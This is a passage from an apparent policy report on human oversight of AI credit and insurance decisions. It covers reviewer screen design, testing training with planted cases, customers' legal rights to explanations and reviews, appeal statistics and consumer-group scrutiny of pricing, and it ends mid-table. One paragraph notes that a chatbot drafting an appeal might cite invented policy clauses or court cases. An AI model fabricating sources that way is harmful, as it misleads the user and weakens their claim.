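When participants could choose, 69 preferred to see the full score, 45 preferred a message saying only whether the score was above or below a boundary, and 35 preferred no AI. Many would also have set the boundary above 50, where the message worked less well. Dreyfuss and Hoong mention that Agarwal and colleagues found no benefit from simplifying the AI's output when members of the public checked facts online, so a bank should test the simpler message on its own staff and loans before relying on it.

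### Asking for a judgement first

Another change to the screen is to hide the AI's output until reviewers have recorded their own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), along with other ways of making people stop and think, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to make it healthier. Those who had to stop and think followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than those who saw its suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some. The better a design worked, the less people liked it, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy hard thinking.

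The evidence from lending is less encouraging. In 90% of cases, Dreyfuss and Hoong asked participants to estimate an applicant's chance of repayment after seeing either the application or the AI's signal, but before seeing the other. In the rest, participants gave an estimate only after seeing both. Neither the timing of the estimate nor the order of the information made a systematic difference to participants' decisions or final estimates.

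The two results may not conflict, because Buçinca and colleagues were trying to stop people following bad advice, whereas the loan specialists ignored good advice. Writing down an opinion is unlikely to make anyone less attached to it. A firm should therefore find out which problem its reviewers have before it chooses a remedy. Writing down a judgement first suits handlers who accept every refusal without opening the file, while officers who trust their own judgement over a sound model may do better with a simpler score.

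### How a firm can test its training

A firm can test most directly whether training works by giving reviewers recommendations it already knows to be right or wrong and seeing what they do. An insurer could take past claims on which its tool made a mistake and experienced handlers have agreed on the correct decision. It would add disguised copies to the normal queue and make sure that no letters about them reached customers. It would also need claims on which the tool was right, because a handler who rejected every recommendation would catch every mistake.

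Some of the planted mistakes should be of a kind that the training did not cover. Otherwise a handler who learned that the tool confuses slow leaks with sudden ones could do well by looking only for leaks. It seems fair to tell staff that test files exist, as long as they can't tell which files are tests.

In an invented example, an insurer gives 20 handlers a half-day of practice on claims that its tool got wrong. It tests them in the month before the training, one month after it and again six months later. For each test, the insurer plants 10 wrong and 40 right recommendations among each handler's files over a month. At 60 files a day, a handler sees about 1,200 files that month, so the planted mistakes make up less than 1% of them.

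The last two columns of the table show the estimated effect of the same behaviour on 1,000 ordinary claims, assuming the tool gets 50 of them wrong.

| Test | Wrong outputs caught, of 200 | Right outputs overridden, of 800 | Overrides per 1,000 claims | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 16 | 39 | +1 |
| One month after | 120 | 16 | 49 | +11 |
| Seven months after | 80 | 24 | 49 | −9 |

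The training worked at first. Handlers caught 50% more mistakes than before and overrode no more good recommendations. Six months later, they caught no more mistakes than they had before the training, and they overrode more good recommendations. Perhaps they remembered that the tool makes mistakes but had forgotten how to recognise them.

A manager who watched only the override rate would have missed this, because the rate rose from 3.9% to 4.9% after the training and stayed there. At one month, 30 of the 49 overrides were corrections and 19 were new mistakes. At seven months there were again 49 overrides, but only 20 were corrections and 29 were new mistakes.

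The insurer should also ask how much of the change could be luck. The rise from 80 to 120 mistakes caught is unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 16 to 24 good recommendations overridden could easily be. To be reasonably sure that the second rise is real, the insurer would need about four times as many good recommendations in each test. Experienced staff have to check each of those files, which is probably the main cost of the exercise.

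A firm testing its training also needs a comparison group. It can train half its handlers now and the rest later, and test both halves at the same time. If the untrained half also goes from 80 to 110 mistakes caught in the first month, most of the improvement must have some other cause, such as a quieter month or a clearer screen.

Managers should be careful about rewarding people for their results. Handlers who earn a bonus for each planted mistake they catch will soon learn to override more recommendations, right or wrong, so any target also has to count the correct ones they override.

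## Can a customer spot and contest a wrong decision?

Customers are fairly good at spotting a false fact about themselves if the lender shows it to them, but much worse at noticing that software has used true facts badly. Customers refused a loan in the EU, the UK or the US have a right to some explanation, and those in the EU and the UK can often have a person review the decision. These rights help most when customers already suspect what went wrong.

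### From the refusal to a fresh decision

In an invented example, a teacher in an EU country applies online for a €6,000 loan to replace her boiler. The bank's software estimates a 14% chance that she will fall behind on the repayments and refuses her within seconds. It has gone wrong in two ways. Her credit file wrongly lists an unpaid debt that belongs to a previous tenant of her flat. The software also works out her income from the past 12 months. That figure is accurate but a poor guide to what she can repay, because she spent eight of those months on parental leave and is now back on full pay.

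She knows none of this when the refusal arrives, so what the notice tells her matters a lot. The Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires the bank to tell her about the refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer her to debt advice. If the bank used automated processing to assess her, it must also tell her so, and explain that she has a right to human assessment and how to contest the decision. Countries must adopt national laws under the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225*.

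The decorator who wanted a van would not get this notice, because the directive protects consumers and she wanted the van for her business. Data protection law still covers her, since it protects individuals whatever they want the money for.

The teacher can next ask what the bank knew about her and how it used that information. Article 15 of the GDPR lets her get a copy of her data, which would show the debt. If software alone made the decision, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Companies and customers have argued for years about what that phrase requires.

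### The €10 phone contract

The leading case, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Viennese court that later handled the case, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy.

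In October 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a sufficient explanation. The company gave her nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to act, so she went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value it assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores the same formula had produced over the surrounding year.

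The Court of Justice of the EU, by contrast, held that customers have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it reached, because they cannot contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The duty applies even if the system is complicated.

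The court suggested that an explanation might work if it tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The bank might write to the teacher: "Without the debt in collection, our estimate would have been 8% instead of 14%, and we would not have refused you automatically." She has no such debt, so she would see that something was wrong. But she would not learn about the problem with her income. To show her that, the bank would have to recalculate the estimate with a higher income, and it has no reason to choose that fact over a dozen others.

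Companies often refuse to explain scores, claiming that their methods are trade secrets. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU about its judgment, explains that such a company must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but countries may not impose such a blanket exclusion.

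CK waited more than five years after the first Austrian judgment for these answers, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract or a boiler. The answers will help customers mainly if companies write better explanations without waiting to be sued.

### Asking a person to look again

Four sets of rights in EU law could help the teacher, and they apply in different circumstances.

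| Source of the right | When it applies | What she can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whenever a company holds her data; the duty to explain the logic covers solely automated decisions | A copy of the data and an explanation |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions that a contract requires or that she agreed to | A person to intervene, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
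| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Any assessment for consumer credit that involves automated processing of her data | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of the assessment and decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person made them | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive makes the biggest difference to a customer's ability to contest a decision. A bank can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR if a person is really involved in the decision, and after the SCHUFA judgment the bank and the customer may argue about whether the bank "draws strongly" on a score. The directive gives customers a right to a review whenever the assessment involved automated processing, so a customer refused by an officer who was given a score has the same right as one refused by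 software alone.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. It applies only if the customer considers that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already give her the same right, so it will probably add little for consumer loans. It could matter more to someone whose life insurance premium depends on an AI system. Article 86 depends on the main high-risk rules to define what is high-risk, and the Omnibus postponed those rules until December 2027, so it isn't clear how useful the article will be before then.

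Suppose the teacher asks for a review. She sends two recent payslips and a letter from the collection agency confirming that the debt isn't hers. The bank's analyst deletes the debt and runs the software again. The estimate falls to 8%, which puts her in the group that needs a person's decision. The analyst reads the payslips, sees that her income has returned to normal and approves the loan. She should also ask the credit agency to correct its file, or the next lender will see the same debt.

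The analyst could easily have treated 8% as a second opinion from the machine and ignored the payslips. He would then have corrected the false fact but left the other fault alone. Article 18 sets no deadline for a review and does not specify who must carry it out or how much time they need. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, Guillem Izquierdo argues that the directive's safeguards may have only a limited effect for consumers. That seems right if banks treat the review as a formality, as some insurers allegedly have.

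Other parts of Article 18 give the teacher specific grounds for contesting the decision. Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, and they cannot base the assessment exclusively on a customer's credit history. She can argue that eight months of parental pay is not relevant to what she earns now. But she cannot demand the loan, because a bank may lend only if its assessment indicates that she is likely to repay. The directive also protects customers when a bank lends after a faulty assessment. Once the bank has signed the agreement, it cannot cancel the loan or worsen its terms because of that fault, unless the customer knowingly withheld or falsified information.

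If the bank still refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority about how the bank handled her data, or go to court. Many countries also have an ombudsman or similar body that settles financial disputes without a court.

### Britain and the United States

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act requires a firm that makes a significant decision by software alone to tell the customer about it and let her give her view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A refused borrower can still ask for her data under Article 15 of the UK's version of the GDPR. The UK has no equivalent of the new EU right to a review when a person was already involved in the decision, but the borrower can complain to the lender about anything, including a careless reviewer.

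The lender normally has eight weeks to answer a complaint. After that, or once the lender has given its final answer, the customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The service is free, and its decision binds the lender if she accepts it. The ombudsman considers whether the lender treated her fairly. It would take a false debt seriously, but a lender can still refuse a loan for sound commercial reasons.

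American law relies more on the letter that tells the customer the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender usually has 30 days from receiving a complete application to send its decision. A refusal must give the main reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the customer failed to reach the required score. If the lender used a credit report, the customer can also get a free copy and dispute errors in it. Federal law gives customers no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

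An American notice might serve the teacher quite well, even if she never thought to ask for an explanation. If the stated reason was "debt in collection", she would learn of the false debt, and "insufficient income" might remind her of the months on leave. But she would then depend on the lender's willingness to reconsider its decision.

### Can people tell that a decision is wrong?

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested how well different explanations help people recognise mistakes like these. Four of the six researchers worked at the FCA and two at the University of Warwick. They recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked them to imagine applying for a credit card. Participants saw five cases in random order, each with the applicant's details, the lender's decision and an explanation. For each case, participants chose whether to accept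 or challenge the decision, and they earned money for each correct answer.

The decisions came from a small decision tree that the researchers had fitted to real credit files. It was right in two cases, one approval and one refusal. The other three were refusals that the researchers counted as wrong:

- The software had used false data. Its explanation mentioned a debt collection account, but the applicant's details showed that there was none.
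- The software had relied too heavily on one fact. It refused someone because of debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000.
- The software had left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

The first of these is an input error, like the teacher's false debt. The other two are logic errors, like the way the bank calculated her income.

Belton and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the software, with the source of each item and how the applicant compared with the average, and warned that the software did not always use every item. The second showed only the facts the software had used, how important each was, and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third added the sources and averages to these facts. The fourth added the exact rule, such as accepting anyone with "less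 than 0.5" debt collection accounts and "less than 0.5" late payments, which in practice means none of either.

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the notices, which told applicants that the tool helped the lender's staff find riskier applications and did not decide alone. The notices also said that the lender would reconsider a decision only if the customer gave a "valid, appropriate reason".

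The table shows the percentage of participants who judged each case correctly. Some figures could be a point out because of rounding.

| Case | Data overview | Facts used | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| False data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Too much weight on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
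| Relevant facts left out | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

People given the data overview were slightly less likely to notice false data than people given other explanations, but much more likely to challenge faulty logic. The difference for false data is only about 2 percentage points, though it is statistically significant in comparisons with two of the other explanations. The differences for faulty logic range from 6 to 20 points. If a lender expected both kinds of error and had to choose one of these explanations, the overview would be the better choice.

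The experiment cannot show that any of the explanations is better than none, because every participant received one. Belton and colleagues left out a group with no explanation because asking people to judge a decision without any information about it would have revealed little. The finding that the overview helped people challenge faulty logic therefore holds only in comparison with the other three explanations.

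The average scores also need careful interpretation because three of the four refusals were wrong. Someone who challenged every refusal and accepted the approval would have scored 80%, more than the average in three of the groups. But at least 93% of participants accepted the correct refusal, so they were judging the decisions rather than challenging every refusal. Many accepted a refusal because the explanation made it look reasonable.

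Participants didn't notice that they did worse with the fuller explanations. With the data overview, 62% thought they had enough information and 72% felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. With the exact rule, the figures were 78% and 76%, although participants did worst overall. A lender that asked customers which letter they preferred could easily choose the least useful one.

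Many people also misunderstood who had made the decision. The notices explained that the tool flagged risky applications for staff to look at, but only 46% of those who saw the data overview and about 34% of those who saw the rule chose the right description of the tool's role. This matters because some of a customer's rights depend on whether a person took part in the decision.

### Why did the overview help?

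Belton and colleagues offer two explanations and stress that both are speculative. The small difference in spotting false data may arise because a false fact is easier to see in a short list, and the overview was the longest list. For errors of logic, they suspect that people who saw how the software reached its decision checked whether it had followed its own rules and forgot to ask whether the rules made sense. The results for the exact rule fit this idea. Adding it to the combined explanation lowered results by 12 points when the software had relied too much on one fact, and by 5 points when it had left out relevant facts.

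A simpler reason may be that the overview listed the high income that the software did not use, next to an average of about £43,000, while the other explanations listed only the facts it did use. Everyone could see the income in the applicant's details, but only people with the overview saw it again in the lender's explanation. This is also conjecture, but a study could test it by giving people the exact rule along with a list of the facts that the rule did not use. If they then challenged the decision as often as people with the overview, the likely cause would be that the other explanations left those facts out.

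The teacher would probably do best with a letter that listed all the data, including an annual income well below her salary, and added a short note that the software had used this figure and the debt. No one in the experiment received quite that letter, so a bank would need to test it.

Real customers face a harder task than the participants did in some ways. Participants had the correct details in front of them and knew that the software could make mistakes. The teacher has to remember what she earned in which month, and may assume that the bank has checked. She must also find documents and write a letter, whereas participants only had to choose "challenge" and pick a reason from a list. But she knows her own life far better than they knew an imaginary applicant's.

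The errors of logic are also open to dispute. The researchers called a refusal wrong if it did not match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. Someone could reasonably think that several unpaid debts were a good reason to refuse even a high earner. Only the case with false data contained a mistake that participants could check.

There is less evidence from insurance. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell studied an automated adviser for life insurance in France in 2023. French law requires the seller to explain how a recommendation fits the customer's characteristics. They found that these explanations did little to help people judge whether a recommendation was sound, and that presenting the explanations as a dialogue increased people's trust, sometimes to their disadvantage.

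The exact rule was the least helpful addition in the FCA's experiment, so the Court of Justice was probably right that a formula is not an explanation. The court suggested telling customers which data would have changed the result, but it is unknown whether this works better. It gives customers something to check, though it also directs their attention to the software's rule, which may discourage them from questioning that rule.

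### Should customers trust a decision more because a person was involved?

A customer is less likely to contest a decision she trusts, and people seem to trust AI more when a person has the final say. Yang and colleagues found this at a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in other people's personal loans.

Researchers trained a model that predicted defaults correctly about 73% of the time. Then 27 bank advisers judged loans before and after seeing the model's risk ratings. The advisers had the same seven facts about each loan as the model, such as its size and the borrower's income and occupation. In 30% of cases, they still disagreed with the model about whether to invest after seeing its rating. Their final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

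In the autumn of 2021, the researchers asked customers visiting two branches to decide whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. Customers decided once alone and again after receiving advice. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and a second group heard that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker. At least one in ten customers would receive the real result of one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 people.

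Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice of a banker who used AI than the advice of the AI alone. The banker and the AI sometimes gave different advice, but on the four loans where they agreed completely, customers still followed the banker more often, in 79% of decisions compared with 68% for the AI. The effect was clear for riskier loans but too small to distinguish from chance for the others. Knowing that the banker had used AI made no significant difference.

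Yang and colleagues then repeated the comparison online with 87 people, giving both groups identical advice and telling them it was right about 70% of the time. People again followed the banker with AI somewhat more. On average, they expected a banker alone to be right less than 70% of the time, so confidence in bankers' ability to predict defaults does not explain the difference. The best explanation the researchers found was that people who felt unsure about their decisions felt more comfortable relying on a person.

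So the banker made the advice more persuasive but no more accurate. Customers still gained, because the advice was right on seven of the ten loans and they had been ignoring too much of it. Payoffs were an estimated 45% or so higher with the banker. That estimate uses a logarithmic scale, which gives heavy weight to avoiding large losses, so it does not mean that a typical customer earned 45% more.

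Whether this kind of trust is deserved depends on how often the advice is right when the customer disagrees with it. If the choice is simply whether to invest, either the customer or the advice must be right, so following the advice helps the customer only if it is right in more than half of those disagreements. Customers could not tell from the banker's presence whether it was. Yang and colleagues warn that having a person in the loop could lead customers to rely on poor advice.

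A similar effect could discourage people from contesting a refusal. A letter that ends "a member of our lending team has reviewed this decision" may reassure the teacher even if the reviewer spent only ten seconds on it. The experiment was about investment advice, so this is only a possibility. She would have good reason to trust the statement if the bank could also tell her what the reviewer had looked at and how often reviewers change a decision. A reviewer's note such as "income low because of parental leave" would have given her a reason to believe someone had read her file.

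### What successful appeals leave out

Insurers and their critics both use appeals as evidence. But a low number of appeals does not show that an insurer's customers are satisfied. Nor does it follow that most refusals are wrong if most appeals succeed.

The best figures on appeals come from American health insurance, many of them published by KFF, a health policy research organisation. In 2023, people with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims. Insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that customers appealed. In Medicare Advantage, where patients often need approval before treatment, patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals that year and at least partly won 81.7% of those appeals. Comparable figures for home or motor insurance are much harder to find.

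The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. In Medicare Advantage, about 117 of every 1,000 refusals led to an appeal, and about 96 of those appeals (82%) succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 883 refusals, so the overall share that were wrong could be anywhere from about 10%, if all 883 were right, to about 98%, if all were wrong.

People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, so the success rate of appeals is higher than the error rate among all decisions. But illness, age, poor English or a small sum can stop others with equally strong cases from appealing. For example, a patient may reasonably decide not to write three letters over a $50 test.

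The result of an appeal does not always show whether the first decision was wrong. A doctor may send a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the refusal and the later approval both made sense on the evidence available at the time. An appeal can also fail when the refusal was wrong, as Nick van Terheyden's first appeal to Cigna did.

The families suing UnitedHealth reason this way. They claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate because, they say, patients who appealed refusals got 90% of them overturned. Even if that figure is correct, it covers only people who appealed and would not show how often the tool's predictions were wrong.

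An insurer could find out much more by checking refusals that nobody contested. Suppose it picks 100 of the 883 at random, has experienced staff review them thoroughly and finds that 20 were wrong. That suggests about 177 of the 883 were wrong. Adding the 96 successful appeals gives about 273, or 27% of all refusals. The sample is small, so the true figure could be several points higher or lower, but that range is far narrower than 10% to 98%. The insurer would also owe money to those 20 customers, which may be one reason insurers don't run such checks more often.

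### Letters written with AI

Customers can now use a chatbot to write their appeal, and some American services draft the letter using the insurer's refusal and the patient's records. A chatbot can also explain what "not medically necessary" means, find the relevant clause in a 40-page policy and put a complaint into formal language. This removes one of the main obstacles to appealing, the difficulty of writing the appeal. The people who gain most may be those who write badly, speak another language or are too ill to spend an evening on an appeal.

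A chatbot can also make a weak appeal look stronger than it is, but it can also damage a good one. If the householder with the ruined kitchen floor asks for help, it might cite an invented policy clause or court case. A handler who notices will have reason to doubt the rest of the letter, so the householder should check each quotation against the policy. By using the chatbot, he may also be giving medical or financial records to another company whose terms he has not read.

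The letter still depends on facts that only the customer can supply, such as the teacher's parental leave. If she asks the chatbot only to "write an appeal against this loan refusal", she may get a page of polite phrases about fairness that would not change an analyst's mind. A more useful request would be: "Here is the data the bank used. Ask me questions to find out what is wrong, missing or out of date." She could then send three sentences and two payslips. There is little evidence on how much such tools improve the result. Success rates published by the companies that sell them have the same selection problem as other appeal statistics, because their users chose to appeal.

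If many more people appeal, the appeal statistics will change even if the insurer's decisions stay the same. Suppose that of the same 1,000 refusals, customers now appeal 400 and win 200. The insurer has corrected about twice as many refusals as before, but the success rate has fallen from 82% to 50%, which the insurer might present as a sign that its refusals have become more accurate. The extra appeals also need reviewers. If the insurer gives its existing staff more than three times as many appeals to handle in the same hours, or uses another language model to answer letters that a language model wrote, customers may find it harder to get a real human review, even if asking for one is easier.

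## How can customers' representatives take part in oversight?

Customers' representatives can advise regulators, take part in consultations inside firms, or challenge firms from outside with tests, complaints and lawsuits. Of these, only a successful lawsuit can force a firm to change its system. Otherwise representatives have to persuade a manager or a regulator to act, and they rarely have enough data to prove their case.

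### What a group can see that one customer cannot

A driver whose insurer quotes her £620 can check that it has her age, car and address right, but she can't see that a similar driver in another town pays £350, or that the expensive postcodes have something in common. An advice charity with thousands of clients might notice both. To judge whether the difference is fair, it would also need to know how much the insurer pays in claims for drivers in each place.

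| Data | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Prices quoted | Insurers and comparison websites; anyone can collect some by asking for quotes |
| Prices paid | Insurers; charities can ask their clients |
| Customers' ethnicity | UK motor insurers say they don't collect it; charities can ask, and the census has figures for neighbourhoods |
| Expected and actual claims costs | Insurers; the regulator can demand them |
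| The pricing model and everything it uses | Insurers and their suppliers |

A charity can therefore often show that a pattern exists, but seldom why.

### Advising the regulator

The UK's Financial Services Consumer Panel is a statutory body that advises the FCA on behalf of customers. The FCA must consider the panel's advice and publish responses from time to time, but it can reject the advice. The panel's *2025/2026 Consumer Panel Annual Report* has one chapter on technology and another on consumer influence. The FCA has made no rules on AI, so none can be traced to the panel.

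Other consumer bodies can respond to the FCA's consultations. The consumer association Which? (2026) told the Mills Review that it wanted the consumer voice to be central to how retail finance uses AI. The review left the main consumer protection rules as they were.

EIOPA has a stakeholder group of 30 people. The industry has 13 seats, academics have four, and consumers share the other 13 with employees, small businesses and professional associations. The group can advise on any of EIOPA's work without being asked. On AI, the clearest influence came from a separate expert group on digital ethics, which also included consumer representatives. In 2021 it proposed six principles for insurers, including fairness, transparency and human oversight, and EIOPA's 2025 Opinion covers similar principles.

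In the US, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) funds consumer representatives to attend its meetings and comment on drafts. One of them, Birny Birnbaum, objected that the draft of the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on AI concentrated on insurers' internal procedures instead of on testing the results for unfair discrimination. The final bulletin encourages such tests but does not require them.

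The NAIC has since developed a tool to help state regulators examine insurers' AI. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026, and the next version was due for 30 days of public comment in September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026). Both consumer representatives and the industry can comment. One trade association said insurers were united in seeing no need for a model law on AI, according to papers from the NAIC (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test* reports that some information from the pilot may stay confidential, which would make it harder for consumer representatives to tell whether the tool works.

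### Consultation inside firms

A bank could show a new refusal letter to a panel of customers before sending it out. It should give the panel cases to judge, and not just ask which version they like, because people in the FCA's experiment on explanations felt best informed by the version that helped them least.

Panels may be more useful for identifying what a system leaves out. If the teacher's bank had told a parents' organisation that it planned to average applicants' income over 12 months, somebody would probably have asked what happens to people who have just returned from leave.

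Customers of a mutual insurer have more formal power because they own it. As members, they can usually vote on directors and ask questions at the annual meeting. But voting on directors is a very imprecise way to object to a claims tool, and turnout is usually low.

The AI Act comes close to requiring firms to consult customers' representatives, but it does not require it. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights assessment for high-risk lending and insurance systems. The firm must identify the groups likely to be affected, the specific harm they might suffer, and what it will do if that harm occurs. It must then notify the supervising authority of the results.

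The article does not oblige the firm to talk to the groups it has identified. The suggestion to do so appears only in recital 96, under which firms "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. A recital helps courts to interpret a law but creates no duty. An insurer could therefore describe the risks to people with diabetes without contacting a diabetes charity.

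Data protection law goes slightly further. When a firm in the EU must carry out a data protection impact assessment, Article 35 of the GDPR requires it to seek the views of customers or their representatives "where appropriate". The firm initially judges when this is appropriate, and it can take its commercial interests and security into account.

### Complaints and lawsuits for a group

In the UK, certain consumer bodies can make a "super-complaint" to the FCA about a feature of a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The FCA must publish a reply within 90 days. Which? used this power on 23 September 2025 to complain about home and travel insurance, including poor claims handling. HFW's *FCA response to Which? super-complaint* reports that the FCA replied on 18 December and accepted, based on complaints and claims acceptance rates, that firms had to do more to comply with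 its rules. Consumer bodies with this power could also use it to complain about an AI claims tool.

EU law lets approved consumer bodies sue on behalf of many people, either to stop a practice or to seek compensation. They can do this for breaches of consumer credit and data protection law, and the AI Act extended this to breaches of its own rules. American patients have tried something similar through class actions, such as those against Cigna and UnitedHealth. Such claims are harder to bring in the UK. In 2021 the Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, partly because nobody had shown what damage each of them had suffered.

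Representatives who act for many customers at once can also waste a reviewer's time. The Financial Ombudsman Service told the Mills Review that some professional representatives had responded to provisional decisions of six to eight pages with submissions of about 200 pages that contained multiple inaccuracies.

### Citizens Advice and the price of car insurance

The charity Citizens Advice used information from its own clients to challenge insurance pricing in Britain. It analysed about 18,000 car insurance costs reported by people who had come to it for help with debt in 2021, and found that people of colour paid on average £250 a year more than white people. The charity did not know what these drivers had cost their insurers in claims, so it could not show discrimination from the gap alone.

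Citizens Advice then posed as a customer in 649 mystery shops, as The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* describes. It used six invented people and eight postcodes, and kept most other details the same, including the car, the job and a clean claims record. Changing the person's name made no significant difference to the price, but insurance cost at least £280 a year more in postcodes where more than half of residents belonged to ethnic minorities.

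Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'* reports the Association of British Insurers' reply that two people of different ethnicities in the same postcode would pay the same premium if everything else about them was equal. Citizens Advice's test supports this, but a rule that treats everyone alike can still be indirect discrimination if it puts one ethnic group at a disadvantage and the firm cannot justify it. Citizens Advice's *People of colour still paying £250 more on car insurance per year* made this argument a year later and called for the FCA to enforce the law.

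The insurers' justification depended on claims costs, which only they and the regulator could see. In December 2025 the FCA published its own analysis, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. They used 6.1 million policies from insurers with 57% of the market, and matched each postcode to census figures for a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 people. They then compared premiums after adjusting for factors including the insurer's expected claims cost, the customer's age group, whether the area was urban, and the type of policy.

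| Area | Residents from minority ethnic backgrounds | Average premium | Difference left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Before the adjustment, the difference for Luton was almost £300, so expected claims and the other factors accounted for roughly nine-tenths of it. *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity*, by Reynolds for the FCA, says the regulator doesn't know why the rest remains and probably can't know. It could reflect overheads, or risks such as motoring convictions that an insurer's claims forecast may leave out.

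The weak point is that expected claims costs come from the insurers' own models. If those models overestimated the risk in Luton, adjusting for expected costs would make an unfair price look justified. Barakov and colleagues checked for this by comparing expected costs with what insurers had actually paid. The gap was similar across most areas, though slightly larger in the tenth of areas with the most minority residents. When they left out policies with no recorded payment, actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the minority share increased, the opposite of what overestimated risk would produce. This is fairly reassuring, but actual costs were missing or zero for 53% of policies, so the researchers could not use them to rerun the main analysis. They also did not have the insurers' full algorithms.

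A second outside test shows what a charity can find out without claims data. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) describes how the University of Bristol obtained more than 1,000 quotes for the same imaginary 40-year-old woman with a five-year-old hatchback, changing only where she lived. Quotes for more deprived areas included an extra 15–20% that the researchers could not directly link to the local risks they had measured, such as crime and collisions. Insurers may know of other risks that explain it, but only someone with their data could check.

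The campaign got the regulator to investigate, but it did not change how insurers set prices. According to Financial Institutions News, the government's motor insurance taskforce noted that the FCA could limit the risk factors insurers use or make them publish their pricing models. The FCA would not intervene directly in pricing, and was not convinced that such steps would reduce premiums. In a letter of July 2026 quoted by Beyond the Vote (2026), Anne Pardoe of Citizens Advice accepted that risk largely explained the differences, but was disappointed that nobody had then explored how to help people who face higher costs. She also wrote that the charity had not yet studied insurers' use of AI in detail.

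### Can lay people make a loan model fairer?

Some researchers have gone further than consultation and let members of the public adjust a lending model themselves. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) showed 388 people a model trained on 700 real loan decisions. The model approved foreigners 0.718 times as often as citizens. If it approved 60% of citizens, it would approve about 43% of foreigners. A common rule of thumb from American law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

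Participants had 20 minutes to look through 300 other applications from the same lender. They could mark decisions as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model gave each fact about an applicant. The researchers then combined everyone's changes, which raised the ratio to 0.814, just above the threshold.

Participants disagreed more than the average suggests. Of the 230 people who changed any weights, the changes made by 115 would, on their own, have made the model fairer to foreigners, while those made by the other 115 would have made it less fair. The two groups did not differ significantly in the weight they gave to nationality, but they did differ over facts such as credit risk and the type of loan, which presumably varied with nationality in the data. Many participants also had another problem in mind, since 58% of the decisions they marked unfair were approvals of citizens and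 only 14% were refusals of foreigners. It is also not known how the changes affected accuracy. The original model was not very accurate, at 62% on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

Taka, Nakao and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness*, did measure accuracy. They used records from Home Credit, whose loans also featured in the experiment on simplified scores. In their first study, 58 people marked decisions and changed weights without seeing the effect. Retraining the model on this feedback lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.0% at worst. Approval rates became slightly more equal by gender, age and marital status, but the ratio of approval rates between age groups rose only from 0.46 to 0.47.

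In the second study, 66 people could see how each change affected accuracy and fairness in their own copy of the model. The table shows the results after the researchers pooled the feedback, where 1 means equal approval rates.

| | Original model | After "unfair" marks | After marks and new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
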